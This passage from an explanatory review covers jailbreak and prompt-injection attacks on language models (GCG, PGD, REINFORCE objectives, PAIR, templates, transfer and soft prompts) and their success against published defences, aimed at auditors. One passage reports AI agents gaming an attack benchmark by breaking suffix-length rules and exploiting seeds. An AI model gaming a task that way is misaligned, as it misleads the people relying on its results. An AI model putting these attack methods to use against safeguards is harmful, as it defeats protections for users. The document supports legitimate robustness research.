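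The noise comes from the Gumbel distribution, which ensures that each token gets the highest noisy score as often as its original score implies. The smaller the temperature T, the closer the weights are to one-hot. After the search, the attack uses the optimised scores to sample real texts until one fools the model. Guo and colleagues also added terms to the loss that favour fluent text and keep its meaning close to the original.

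GBDA worked well on classifiers. It reduced BERT's accuracy on news stories to 2.5%, compared with 10.6% for a leading black-box attack. It did poorly on chat models, producing none of the exact target strings in Zou and colleagues' tests on Vicuna and Llama 2. Changing a classifier's answer is easier than making a chat model produce an exact reply.

*Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2024) points to another likely cause. GBDA draws nearly one-hot weights, but nothing in the method makes its underlying scores settle on one token. The paper's attack uses no random draws and applies PGD directly to the weights. After each gradient step, it projects the weights to the nearest set of non-negative values that sum to 1.

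Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a gradient step changes these to 0.8, 0.3 and −0.1. The projection subtracts 0.05 from the first two and sets the third to zero, which leaves 0.75, 0.25 and 0 and so removes the third token. In a test on Falcon, an open model, this process reduced about 65,000 possible tokens at each position to around 10.

A second projection limits how evenly the attack can spread the remaining weights. It uses the Gini index, 1 − Σπⱼ², which is 0.375 in this example and zero when a single token has all the weight. After every step, the attack takes the token with the largest weight at each position, computes the exact loss of the resulting text, and keeps the best text found so far. An auditor who optimised the vectors freely, without converting them back to real tokens, would get a *soft prompt*, which usually matches no text.

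Given 60 seconds per prompt on Vicuna, PGD succeeded on 87% of prompts, GCG on 83% and GBDA on 40%. PGD took about 28 steps a second and GCG 0.3, because GCG has to score hundreds of candidates at each step. Geisler and colleagues had tuned PGD on this model with half of the test prompts, which may have inflated its success rate. They also found that PGD sometimes needed many steps to find a better text, and that effective real text seemed much harder to find than effective blends.

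### Choosing what the search rewards

All these attacks on chat models try to make the model produce a fixed target text. For harmful requests, Zou and colleagues chose an opening in which the model agrees and restates the request. They reasoned that a model that has begun to comply will usually continue. A complete answer would be a worse target, because many different answers would count as failures of the model and the chosen one might be very unlikely. If the target is only the first word, the suffix can produce it by changing the subject.

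But an agreeable opening is only a proxy for a failure. In *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) describe a case in which GCG raised the probability of the target opening above 60% in Google's Gemma 1.1 7B, but the model then finished its reply harmlessly. They also saw replies that began with a refusal but then answered the request, a failure that a search for an agreeable opening does not reward. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) note in *NonTextual Target Attack* that Llama 3 usually begins its answers with a different word from the standard target, so GCG has to change the model's phrasing as well as stop it from refusing.

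Geisler and colleagues replace the fixed target with a reward, R, between 0 and 1. A second language model, the judge, reads each reply and gives it a score. The attack looks for the input x with the highest average reward over the replies y that the model might give:

maximise E[ R(y) ], with y drawn from p(y | x)

Generating text is a series of discrete choices, so the auditor cannot simply compute the gradient of the reward. REINFORCE, a standard method from reinforcement learning, uses the gradient of each sampled reply's log-probability instead:

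gradient ≈ Σᵢ (Rᵢ − average reward of the other replies) × ∇ log p(yᵢ | x)

For example, suppose the auditor wants any reply that recommends bananas, and the judge scores three sampled replies 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. Each reply's weight is its score minus the average of the other two, so the weights are 0.9 − 0.15 = +0.75, 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 and 0.1 − 0.55 = −0.45. A gradient step with these weights makes the first reply more likely and the other two less likely, and the auditor did not have to write any of them in advance.

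At the start of an attack, nearly every reply may be a refusal with a reward close to zero. The attack's samples therefore include the usual agreeable opening, a random reply, the model's most likely reply, and the most likely harmful reply found so far. The table shows success rates, in per cent, on 200 HarmBench requests.

| Model | GCG, fixed opening | GCG, reward | PGD, fixed opening | PGD, reward |
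|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57 | 88 | 56 | 82 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63 | 87 | 54 | 84 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 56 | 17 | 22 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35 | 73 | 57 | 69 |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86 | 95 | 87 | 94 |

In the GCG runs, the same judge supplied the reward and determined which attacks had succeeded, so the optimization could have exploited the judge's mistakes. The PGD runs used a different judge for the reward, and success still rose on all five models, so such mistakes are unlikely to explain the whole gain.

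The choice of objective made the most difference against a defence called circuit breaking, which trains a model so that its activations are disrupted when it starts a harmful answer. With a fixed opening as its objective, GCG succeeded against a defended Llama 3 in 2% of cases, so an auditor who ran only this standard version would have found the defence almost perfect. With the reward as its objective, GCG succeeded in 23% of cases. Success reached 50% when the attack started from harmful replies that the undefended model had given, but only on the requests for which such replies existed.

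Geisler and colleagues also tested how much the gradient contributed on Llama 3. Choosing candidate swaps at random gave the worst results under either objective, so the gradient helped. But random swaps with the reward objective beat standard GCG by a large margin, so the choice of objective mattered more than the gradient in that test.

Huang and colleagues use a safety classifier's estimate of whether a reply is unsafe as their objective. They report an average success rate of 96.8% on recent open models after 100 steps, over 40 percentage points above other gradient attacks. Those attacks also had only 100 steps, a fifth of GCG's usual number, so the gap might narrow in a longer search. Geisler and colleagues suggest that auditors could also use rewards to look for problems other than harm, such as factual errors or knowledge that a developer has tried to remove.

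### Comparing and redesigning the optimisers

Papers on new attacks use different models, targets and time limits, which makes their results hard to compare. *Claudini* (2026), by researchers from MATS, Imperial College London and institutes in Tübingen, tested 33 published methods on the same task. Each method had to find a 15-token suffix that makes a model output ten randomly chosen tokens. Random targets have no meaning for an attack to exploit, so the test measures only how well each method searches.

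Every attack had a budget of 10¹⁷ FLOP (single arithmetic operations). For a model with seven billion parameters and 25 tokens of input and output, this is enough for about 286,000 forward passes, slightly more than a standard GCG run uses. The researchers also tuned the settings of the 25 best methods on one model, running 100 trials of an automatic search for each method. The table gives the average loss on new targets across five open models, where lower is better.

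| Method | Default settings | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 11.01 | – |
| AutoPrompt | 9.24 | – |
| PGD | 4.44 | – |
| GCG | 4.43 | 3.26 |
| MAC | 3.85 | 2.74 |
| I-GCG | 3.43 | 2.51 |
| TAO | 3.26 | 3.46 |
| Best agent-designed methods | 1.85 | – |

MAC, I-GCG and TAO are variants of GCG. MAC smooths the gradient by averaging it over several steps, and I-GCG changes how the gradient passes back through the network. TAO evaluates swaps first by how closely their direction matches the gradient's, and only then by the size of the change. In the toy example, "tropical" would have ranked first by direction alone. Tuning the original GCG lowered its loss to 3.26, close to the lowest loss any variant reached with default settings. PGD and GCG performed equally well here, so PGD's speed advantage on Vicuna did not appear when the amount of computation was fixed.

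These rankings apply to optimisers, not complete attacks, because the researchers removed features designed for harmful requests. For example, they replaced the judge in the reward version of GCG with a reward equal to the share of target tokens in the right place, which is almost always zero when the target is random. This version came near the bottom of the full list, with a loss of about 16.

The researchers then had AI agents design new optimisers. Claude Opus 4.6 received the code and results of the existing methods, wrote a new method, ran it, and used the result to plan the next. It repeated this for about 100 rounds. By the sixth round, it had beaten the best tuned method on the model it was working with. Its two best designs both averaged a loss of 1.85, but on Llama-2-7B their losses were 4.17 and 4.49, no lower than plain GCG's 4.15, even though the agent had used that model during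 development.

Most of the progress came from recombining parts of published methods and adjusting their settings. One of the two best designs merges I-GCG's changes to the gradient with two versions of ADC, an attack that, like PGD, optimises blends of tokens. The new ideas were mainly ways to restart a search that had got stuck. When Claude started with only GCG and internet access, its best loss on the training targets was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the full library of earlier work.

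The agents also looked for shortcuts. In one run, after it stopped finding real improvements, Claude made the suffix longer than the rules allowed, searched for lucky random seeds, and started new attacks from earlier successful suffixes. The loss on the training target fell sharply, but the methods did not work well on new targets. GPT-5.5 noticed that the suffix was longer than the target, so the suffix could simply contain the target text. An auditor who uses agents this way needs to test the agents' methods on targets the agents have not seen.

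The improved optimisers also worked on more realistic tasks. Meta-SecAlign-70B is a model trained to resist *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model should treat only as data. In 50 tests, the attacker tried to make it output one chosen word instead of following the user's harmless instruction. The best tuned existing method succeeded in 82% of the tests and the best agent-designed methods in 100%, although the agents had developed them on other models with random targets. In a separate experiment on an open safeguard model, agent-designed attacks succeeded in up to 80% of held-out tests, compared with 48% for the best existing method.

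An auditor testing Meta-SecAlign with the best tuned method would have reported that the model resisted 9 of the 50 attacks. A method that combined mostly familiar parts in a different way found a failing input in all 50 cases. The researchers argue that developers should have to show that a defence withstands attacks redesigned automatically in this way before it is accepted as robust.

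## Do gradient attacks beat black-box attacks on language models?

Most of the tests in the last section compared gradient attacks with each other, but whether auditors need gradients depends on how these attacks compare with methods that need only the model's replies. Gradient attacks on language models do not reliably have the highest success rate, and they usually take more compute, but they find failures that other methods miss.

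### Attacks that need no gradients

The simplest black-box attacks are *template attacks*, in which the attacker puts the request into one ready-made prompt after another. A template might give the model a role to play or specify a format for its answer.

PAIR, short for Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement, uses a second language model to write the prompts. Suppose a shop's chatbot has instructions never to mention bananas, and an auditor wants to know whether a customer could get it to do so. PAIR works as follows:

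1. The attacker model reads the goal and writes a prompt.
2. The chatbot replies.
3. A judge, usually another language model, decides whether the reply mentions bananas.
4. The attacker model reads its last prompt, the reply and the verdict, and writes a new prompt.

The loop repeats until an attempt succeeds or the queries run out. Because a language model writes the prompts, they read as ordinary language. PAIR and template attacks need only black-box access.

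PRS combines a hand-written template with random search. It adds a suffix to the request, as GCG does, but changes the suffix's tokens at random and keeps a change only if the loss falls. Square Attack does roughly the same to images. PRS needs output probabilities to compute the loss, so it requires grey-box access.

### Success rates

The broadest evidence on success rates comes from Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They attacked 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. For each one, they picked the methods they thought most likely to work from four kinds:

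- **Gradients.** They used GCG.
- **Reinforcement learning.** An attacker model gets five tries per session and sees the reply and a score after each. Training then adjusts its weights to make high-scoring prompts more likely.
- **Search.** Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposes variations on earlier prompts, and another model scores the results. Each search could use up to 800 queries.
- **People.** More than 500 contestants competed for $20,000 in prizes.

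The table shows the results of the automated attacks. For search attacks against a filter or an added prompt, the protected model is Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Defence | How it works | Attack | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Search | 99 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Search | 95 |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt | Gradients | 96 |
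| RPO | Adds a protective prompt | Reinforcement learning | 98 |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to disrupt harmful answers | Reinforcement learning | 100 |
| StruQ | Trains the model against injected instructions | Reinforcement learning | 100 |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model against injected instructions | Search | 96 |
| Protect AI | Filters inputs | Search | 90 |
| PromptGuard | Filters inputs | Search | 94 |
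| PIGuard | Filters inputs | Search | 71 |
| Model Armor | Filters inputs | Search | 90 |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | Search | 76, or 95 if the attacker knows the defence |

The twelfth defence, Data Sentinel, tests whether an input stops a second model from repeating a secret key. An attack using reinforcement learning evaded this test every time and made the protected model do the attacker's task instead of the user's, with over 80% accuracy.

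People did even better than the automated attacks. Contestants and the search attack both attempted 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69%. The best contestant to attempt all 29 succeeded in 75%. The comparison favours people somewhat, because many of them tried each scenario and the search ran only once.

Nasr and colleagues call current gradient attacks on text "still unreliable" and generally recommend methods that work directly on text. They point out that a small change in wording can have a large and unpredictable effect, and that GCG needs a long search to find even a short suffix. They contrast this with image classifiers, where PGD broke defences far more effectively than any person could.

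However, their experiments are weak evidence of how good gradient attacks are. They ran GCG against only one of the 12 defences, partly because Gemini and Model Armor are closed. Against that defence, RPO, GCG reached 96% and reinforcement learning 98%, a difference too small to rank them. The reinforcement learning attack on RPO was also not a black-box attack, because its score depended partly on the probability of a target text.

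The results on circuit breaking are less favourable to gradient attacks. GCG succeeded at most half the time in Geisler and colleagues' tests, while reinforcement learning reached 100% in Nasr and colleagues' tests. The two groups may not have attacked the same model, but an auditor who had used only GCG could have badly overestimated this defence.

Gradient attacks have also improved since October 2025. The agent-designed optimisers in *Claudini* broke Meta-SecAlign in all 50 tests, but they had to make it output one chosen word. Nasr and colleagues' search had to make the model take harmful actions with software tools, so the results do not show which attack is better.

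An earlier paper, *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024), tested five attacks on ten open models, using 300 requests from HarmBench. GCG, the only attack that needed gradients, succeeded in 28% of cases on average. Among the gradient-free attacks, PAIR succeeded in 13% and PRS in 89%. GCG beat PAIR on nine of the ten models but lost to PRS on all ten.

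Random search may have beaten GCG because of the template it was paired with. PRS wraps the request in a template already known to be effective, while GCG only adds a suffix. Geisler and colleagues found that, within GCG on Llama 3, random swaps do worse than gradient-guided ones. An auditor with the weights could use the template and the gradient together.

GCG's results also depend heavily on the test setup. Geisler and colleagues found that it succeeded in 35% of cases on Llama 3 8B, while Boreiko and colleagues found 9%. One likely reason is that Boreiko and colleagues gave every model the safety instructions written for Llama 2.

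GCG's gibberish may also be a handicap, because a developer can filter it out. Boreiko and colleagues built a filter that counts how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in a trillion tokens of ordinary text. It rejects a prompt if the pairs in any run of eight tokens are too rare. They set the threshold so that 99.9% of natural text would pass.

The filter stopped the ordinary versions of GCG and PRS almost completely. But when the two attacks were limited to swaps that would pass the filter, GCG succeeded in 24% of cases and PRS in 82%. PAIR stayed at 13%, so its readable prompts gave it no advantage over the adapted attacks.

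### Costs

Counting queries is a poor way to compare costs. One step of GCG runs the model on hundreds of short inputs, while one step of PAIR generates a full reply and also runs an attacker model. Boreiko and colleagues count arithmetic operations instead, using a standard estimate:

FLOP for a forward pass ≈ 2 × number of parameters × number of tokens

For a model with eight billion parameters that handles 500 tokens of input and output, the estimate is 8 × 10¹² FLOP, or 8 TFLOP (trillion operations). The total for an attack includes any other models it uses.

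By this measure, PRS also used little compute. In a smaller test on Llama 2 7B, it succeeded in 90% of cases with a median of about 34,000 TFLOP. By the same formula, a standard GCG run on a model of that size takes about 90,000 TFLOP, even if the input and output total only 25 tokens. But the PRS figure excludes the work that went into its template. Boreiko and colleagues note that a list of ready-made attacks copied from the internet would likewise seem to require no compute.

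In 2026, other researchers measured how the success of GCG, PAIR and a template attack grew with computation. They tested ten open models on HarmBench and on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests. For each attack, they added up the FLOP used at every step and found the total at which it had succeeded on half the requests.

One of the models was Tulu 3 8B, which the Allen Institute for AI has released at several stages of training. Against the final version, the attacks reached 50% success on HarmBench at these costs:

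- **GCG:** about 504 TFLOP
- **PAIR:** about 72 TFLOP
- **Templates:** about 26 TFLOP

On JailbreakBench, the figures were 494 for GCG, 83 for PAIR and 27 for templates. GCG cost six to seven times as much as PAIR and 18 to 19 times as much as templates.

Every attack had only ten steps, whereas GCG normally gets 500, so the success rates are a poor guide to what GCG can achieve. The limit does not explain the compute gap on this model, because GCG reached 50% success within ten steps. It used roughly 0.5% of the computation in a standard run, which takes about 100,000 TFLOP on a model of this size. On some other models, GCG had not reached 50% when the test ended, but it might have with a longer run.

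The researchers also found that GCG needed about twenty times as much compute against a Qwen2.5 model with seven billion parameters as against the smallest they tested, which has half a billion. They conclude that larger models resist GCG better. Most of the increase probably comes from the size of the larger model, since each pass through it takes about 15 times as much compute. The success rates are better evidence for their conclusion. After ten steps, GCG's success rate on JailbreakBench was 98% against the smaller model and 67% against the larger one, while PAIR's fell only from 99% to 94%.

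PAIR's success rates may be too high, because the judge saw only the latest prompt and the reply, not the original goal. In one run reported as a success, the goal was to get advice on downloading pirated files without being caught. By the tenth step, the attacker model was asking how to share open-source software, and the judge still marked the reply as unsafe. It is unclear how often PAIR's prompts changed the goal like this. GCG cannot change the goal, because it leaves the request as written.

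Repetition also helped the template attack. In another example, the model refused a request on the second step, then answered it on the tenth, although the template was the same. Some of the successes after ten steps may therefore come from chance differences between replies.

Auditors rarely lack the compute for a gradient attack on a small model. A modern data-centre chip can perform hundreds of TFLOP per second, so ten steps of GCG on Tulu 3 should take seconds and a standard run minutes. The compute needed grows with the size of the model and the number of requests, though one search for a universal suffix can cover many requests. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence should not count as secure if a cluster of chips can break it in a day. By that standard, a model is not protected just because an attack takes 500 TFLOP instead of 26.

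### Failures that other attacks miss

The same 2026 experiment gives a reason to run gradient attacks even when they succeed less often. The table shows each attack's success rate on JailbreakBench after ten steps, in per cent.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, after supervised fine-tuning | 34 | 40 | 51 |
| Tulu 3 8B, final version | 58 | 78 | 88 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67 | 94 | 93 |
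| Qwen3 4B | 28 | 96 | 83 |
| Qwen3 4B SafeRL | 63 | 74 | 84 |

GCG has the lowest success rate in every row, so an auditor choosing a single attack from this table would not pick it. For Tulu 3, leaving out GCG would do little harm, because all three attacks succeed more often against the final version than against the earlier one.

The attacks give conflicting results for the last two models, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 4B SafeRL, which is the same model after additional safety training by reinforcement learning. After this training, PAIR's success rate fell from 96% to 74%, while GCG's rose from 28% to 63%. An auditor who used only PAIR would report that the training had worked, and one who used only GCG would report that it had made the model less safe. The success rate of Templates barely changed. The results on HarmBench were similar, with PAIR falling from 98% to 75% and GCG rising from 36%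 to 67%.

The researchers suggest that the safety training covered the wrong kind of input. The training used adversarial prompts in natural language, while GCG finds strings of tokens that are often unlike anything in the training data. That could explain why the training did not help against GCG, but not why it made GCG much more successful. They did not test the explanation, for instance by adding gibberish suffixes to the training and measuring GCG's success rate again.

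The safety training may still have been worthwhile. An attacker can choose the best method for each model, and the highest success rate in the table falls from 96% for the original model to 84% for the safety-trained one. But as with AutoAttack, the three methods together may succeed on more requests than the best one alone. The published averages do not show how much the successes overlap, so an auditor would need each method's results on each request to calculate the combined success rate.

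Black-box attacks differ from one another just as much. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had AI agents turn published papers into working code for 30 attacks, none of which used gradients. They ran them on ten models with the same requests and judge. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.1, the attacks had an average success rate of 29.5%. The most successful reached 94%, while six, including TAP, a relative of PAIR, never succeeded.

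GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, looked the most robust, with an average attack success rate of 9%. Half of the attacks never succeeded against it, but one succeeded 82% of the time. An auditor who tried a few attacks at random could easily have missed that weakness.

The best kind of attack also depended on the model. On GPT-5.1, attacks that drew many candidate prompts and kept the best succeeded in 51% of cases, compared with 27% for attacks such as PAIR, which revise prompts based on the model's replies. On GPT-4, the first kind succeeded in 45% of cases and the second in 72%. Fang and colleagues recommend testing with a small but diverse set of attacks instead of a single one.

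These results complicate the case for gradient attacks, because an auditor with black-box access can also widen the range of failures found, to some extent, by adding more black-box attacks. The case for including gradient search is stronger if it finds inputs that none of the other attacks would produce. The results on Qwen3 4B SafeRL suggest that it does, since GCG revealed a change that neither PAIR nor templates detected. But that test included only two attacks of other kinds, and one of the 30 in *Jailbreak Foundry* might also have detected the change.

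### Transfer attacks

Transfer attacks let an auditor without a model's weights use gradients indirectly. In 2023, Zou and colleagues showed that suffixes made with GCG on small open models could also work on commercial chat models. This was one of the main reasons GCG attracted attention, because it meant that keeping the weights secret did not fully protect a model from gradient attacks.

Transfer has since proved much less dependable. Later studies often found that GCG suffixes worked inconsistently on other models, sometimes even on much weaker ones. The 2026 cost comparison tested transfer by optimising suffixes on Qwen2.5 0.5B and trying them on Qwen3 8B, an open model that stood in for a closed one. The suffixes succeeded in 15% of cases on HarmBench and 6% on JailbreakBench, compared with at least 98% on the source model.

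The success rate rose over the first few steps of the search and then levelled off. The researchers conclude that the quality of the suffixes and the robustness of the target limited the success rate, rather than a lack of computation. That may be right, but ten steps are too few to rule out a later improvement. They also did not report running GCG directly on Qwen3 8B, so it is unclear how much access to its weights would have helped an auditor.

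Transfer attacks can be useful even at a low success rate, because each success is a real failure of the target model. Trying an existing suffix on another model takes a single query, and optimising a suffix on a half-billion-parameter model takes much less compute than attacking a large target directly.

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025), Ball, Hasrati and colleagues studied why only some suffixes transfer. They ran GCG on four open models, using 100 random seeds for each of 100 harmful requests, which gave 10,000 suffixes per model. They tried each suffix on the other requests too. Some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others.

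Their explanation uses the *refusal direction*, a pattern in a model's activations that is associated with refusing. To find it, they take the average activations for a set of harmful prompts and subtract the average for a set of harmless ones:

v = average(harmful) − average(harmless)

Earlier work had shown that adding v to the activations makes a model refuse harmless prompts, while subtracting it makes the model refuse fewer harmful ones. Ball and colleagues then measure how far a suffix moves the activations away from refusal. If a is the list of activations for the prompt alone and a′ is the list with the suffix added,

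push = a · v − a′ · v

Suppose there are only two activations and the refusal direction v is (1, 0). If the prompt alone gives (3, 1) and the suffix changes this to (1, 2), the push is 3 − 1 = 2. The suffix also shifts the second activation by 1, at right angles to v.

Suffixes that pushed a model's activations further from the refusal direction were more likely to transfer. Shifts at right angles to that direction mattered less, and their effect varied between models. Requests that activated the refusal direction only weakly before a suffix was added were easier to attack. Similarity in meaning between two requests explained less than 5% of the variation in success on any of the four models.

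An auditor could use these findings to choose which suffixes to try on a closed model. Ball and colleagues report that adapting the attack to the findings raised its success rate. However, the auditor can measure the push only on an open model and has to hope that the closed model reacts similarly.

The choice of source model also matters. Suffixes made on Llama 3.2, which was harder to break, transferred better to Qwen 2.5 than Qwen's did to Llama. This evidence comes from one pair of small models, and Qwen is also the easier target, which could explain some of the difference. Still, it suggests that the 15% result may understate how well suffixes can transfer, because the source model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, is very easy to break. A suffix that is just good enough to defeat a weak model may have little effect on a stronger one, so an auditor who must rely on transfer should also try suffixes made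 on the most robust open models available.

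## Can attacks on embeddings show what a model still knows?

The suffixes in the last two sections all consisted of real tokens. An auditor with the weights can drop that restriction and feed the model any vectors in place of token embeddings. A successful attack would be weak evidence about what users' prompts can do, but some audits instead test whether a model still contains knowledge that its developer has tried to remove.

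Developers try to remove knowledge from a model by *unlearning*, which is further training meant to make the model forget something, such as a person's private data, a copyrighted book or hazardous biology. An unlearned model may stop giving out the information but still hold it in its weights. Auditors can test for this by optimising a soft prompt until the model outputs the information, but success may not show that the model still held it, because the soft prompt itself can supply the information.

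### Optimising vectors instead of tokens

Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, add one or more vectors, called soft tokens, after the embeddings of the question. If x is the question's embeddings and s is the soft prompt, each step is

sₜ₊₁ = sₜ − α · sign(∇L(x, sₜ))

This is the PGD step from the section on images, without the projection, because the attack doesn't limit how far the vectors can move. All the vectors change at once. Schwinn and colleagues tried five ways of following the gradient and found that signed steps were the most stable.

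In the earlier toy example, where the loss was 1 + (u − 1)² + (v − 1)², the best real token gave "banana" a probability of 22%. A soft token can start at the embedding of "chair", (0, 0), where the gradient is (−2, −2). With α = 0.1, the first step takes it to (0.1, 0.1) and the tenth to (1, 1). The loss there is 1, so the probability of "banana" is 37%. No token has the embedding (1, 1), but the attack doesn't have to return to a real token, so it doesn't need to shortlist candidates or score them exactly. When Schwinn and colleagues used such attacks to make chat models start their responses agreeably, individual attacks took nine steps on average.

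An *individual* attack optimises a separate soft prompt for each question. A universal one, like GCG's universal suffix, has to serve N questions at once, so it minimises their average loss:

(1/N) × [ L(x₁, s) + L(x₂, s) + … + L(x_N, s) ]

The auditor can then try a universal soft prompt on questions that played no part in the optimisation.

### A model trained to forget Harry Potter

Schwinn and colleagues tested a version of Llama 2 that Microsoft researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. They used GPT-4 to write 55 questions with short answers, and for each question they set an agreeable opening to the model's reply as the attack's target. They checked by hand that no opening contained the answer, so matching the target required the model to start answering, but not to answer correctly.

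Each attack ran for 100 steps, and a question counted as answered if the right answer appeared in the output at any step. The tests also decoded text from the model's intermediate layers, which gave the attack more chances to succeed. The table shows the best result for each kind of test.

| Model and test | Questions answered (%) |
|---|---|
| Original Llama 2, no attack | 34.5 |
| Unlearned model, no attack | 3.6 |
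| Unlearned model, individual soft prompts | 25.5 |
| Unlearned model, universal soft prompt | 30.9 |
| Unlearned model, universal soft prompt on new questions | 28.6 |
| Unlearned model, 100 random samples per question | 27.8 |

Before the attack, the unlearned model generated text about a character in a different novel when asked for the name of Harry's godfather, but under attack it output "Sirius Black."

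The universal attack seems to have recovered nearly everything the original model knew, but the comparison is uneven because the original model had one attempt at each question and the attack had at least 100. Using output from the final layer alone, the attack had a success rate of 25.5%. Longer soft prompts did worse. Schwinn and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which the vectors become so specialised in producing the opening that the rest of the reply gets worse.

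The method in the last row of the table needs no gradients. Schwinn and colleagues asked each question 100 times with the output's randomness increased, and the right answer appeared almost as often as under the best attack. The soft prompts were more reliable per attempt. Once an attack had triggered the opening, 9.7% of its outputs were correct, compared with 3.6% of the random samples. But an auditor who could only query this model and adjust its randomness would have reached much the same conclusion.

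The researchers also used TOFU, a set of questions about fictional authors whom no model could have read about before TOFU was released. They taught Llama 2 the facts, then used two unlearning methods to remove the facts for 1% of the authors. Without an attack, the two unlearned models scored 0.28 and 0.26 on ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a reply shares with the correct answer. When attacked with soft prompts, the models scored between 0.49 and 0.54, and up to 0.52 on new questions.

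These scores are harder to interpret than the Harry Potter results. Suppose the correct answer is "His father was a florist" and the model replies "His father was a barber". The reply contains four of the five words, so it scores high even though it is wrong. A soft prompt that only made the model answer in full sentences could raise the score in this way. Schwinn and colleagues did not run the same attack on a copy of Llama 2 that had not been trained on the authors, which would have shown how much of the rise came from wording.

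### Text from models that never learned it

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran that comparison with a different attack in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*. They optimised soft prompts to make the model output the correct answer itself. If the attack failed after 3,000 steps, they doubled the number of soft tokens, up to 16. They reasoned that unlearning had worked if the answer was harder to draw out than before.

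The table shows the average number of soft tokens needed for the TOFU answers.

| Model | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the authors | 3.07 | 3.11 |
| Trained on the authors | 2.95 | 3.21 |
| Trained, then unlearned (range over seven methods) | 3.06–3.40 | 3.11–3.33 |

The attack extracted the answers from every model, including the ones that had never learned them. The number of soft tokens it needed differed little between models, and none of the differences was statistically significant. That number varied so much from answer to answer that the test could have missed a small difference, but a difference that small would not help to judge a particular model. When Chen and colleagues allowed 10,000 steps, one or two soft tokens were enough for every answer.

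Llama 2 is the better control because it was released before TOFU, so it could not have been trained on it. The Harry Potter part of the experiment has no such control. It compares the unlearned model with Llama 3, which needed a similar number of soft tokens but was almost certainly trained on text about Harry Potter.

They then tried text that no model could know. They generated random strings from the 94 visible characters on a standard keyboard and optimised a soft prompt to make the model output each string, without including a question. One soft token could make the model output 150 characters, and ten could make it output more than 400. They ran each test on five strings and succeeded every time, although some searches needed several restarts. They stopped at ten tokens because of their computing budget, so longer strings may be possible.

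### How much a soft prompt can hold

Counting bits explains why a soft prompt can do this but a short suffix cannot. A choice among n equally likely options carries log₂ n bits, so a character chosen at random from a set of 94 carries about 6.55 bits.

| Text or input | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 150 random characters | 150 × log₂ 94 | 983 |
| 400 random characters | 400 × log₂ 94 | 2,622 |
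| Suffix of 20 tokens, vocabulary of 32,000 | 20 × log₂ 32,000 | 299 |
| One soft token of 4,096 numbers, 16 bits each | 4,096 × 16 | 65,536 |

If the model's output involves no randomness, each suffix leads to exactly one output. There are 2²⁹⁹ possible 20-token suffixes and 2⁹⁸³ possible strings, so these suffixes can produce at most one string in 2⁶⁸⁴. For almost every random string of this length, no 20-token suffix can force the model to produce it, however good the search. Suffixes would need at least 66 tokens for there to be as many of them as there are strings. A single soft token can hold 66 times as much information as the string.

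That is a theoretical maximum, and real models use only part of it. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) measured how much in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*. They kept each model's weights fixed and optimised one vector to make the model reproduce a given text. They then compared the model's uncertainty about the text, in bits, with and without the vector.

For Llama-3.1-8B, one vector removed about 4,900 bits of uncertainty from passages of old books, 4,800 from fan fiction published after the model's release, and 4,500 from random words. These amounts are about 7% of the theoretical maximum, but over four times what 150 random characters require. The model could reproduce up to 1,568 tokens of the books and 792 of random words from a single vector. The number of bits hardly depended on whether the model could have seen the text. An audit that tests whether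 some soft prompt can produce the forgotten text will therefore give a positive result for almost any text of moderate length.

Real answers are usually much shorter than 150 random characters, and a model trained on English needs fewer bits to produce them. If the model gives the right word a probability of one in a thousand, the attack has to supply only about ten bits, and a single ordinary token can carry 15. A suffix can also contain the answer itself. Chen and colleagues suggest that attacks on text might be more suitable than soft prompts for auditing unlearning because they are weaker, but they can also supply the answer.

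### Aiming at the opening instead of the answer

Chen and colleagues conclude that soft-prompt attacks are too powerful to audit unlearning at all, but their experiments support this only for attacks optimised towards the answer. In those attacks, the gradient carries information about the answer into the soft prompt at every step. Schwinn and colleagues instead optimised towards a response opening that did not contain the answer.

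When asked for the village near Hogwarts, the unlearned model responded that the books did not name it. Under attack, it output "Hogsmeade". The loss in that attack depended on the question, the opening and the model's weights. The soft prompt could hold 65,536 bits, enough to encode the name, but neither the question nor the opening contained it, so the most plausible source is the model.

The same argument explains why a soft prompt optimised on about a quarter of the questions still recovered 28.6% of the answers to the rest. Even if a few of the openings had hinted at their own answers, they could hardly have revealed the answers to questions the attack never used.

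The experiment with random strings does not refute the Harry Potter result, but it does show that an audit cannot treat successful optimisation towards the forgotten text as proof of memory. The Harry Potter result also has a weakness, because 100 attempts give a model many chances to guess the answer. A made-up name like "Hogsmeade" is very hard to guess, but an answer such as "a snake" is not. Without a comparison model that was never trained on the books, we cannot tell how many of the 17 correct answers under the best attack were lucky guesses.

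Other evidence makes it unlikely that luck explains most of them. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) found that testers could consistently extract more than a baseline amount of knowledge from the same model. Chen and colleagues also got the model to reveal all the supposedly forgotten information by rewording the prompts by hand.

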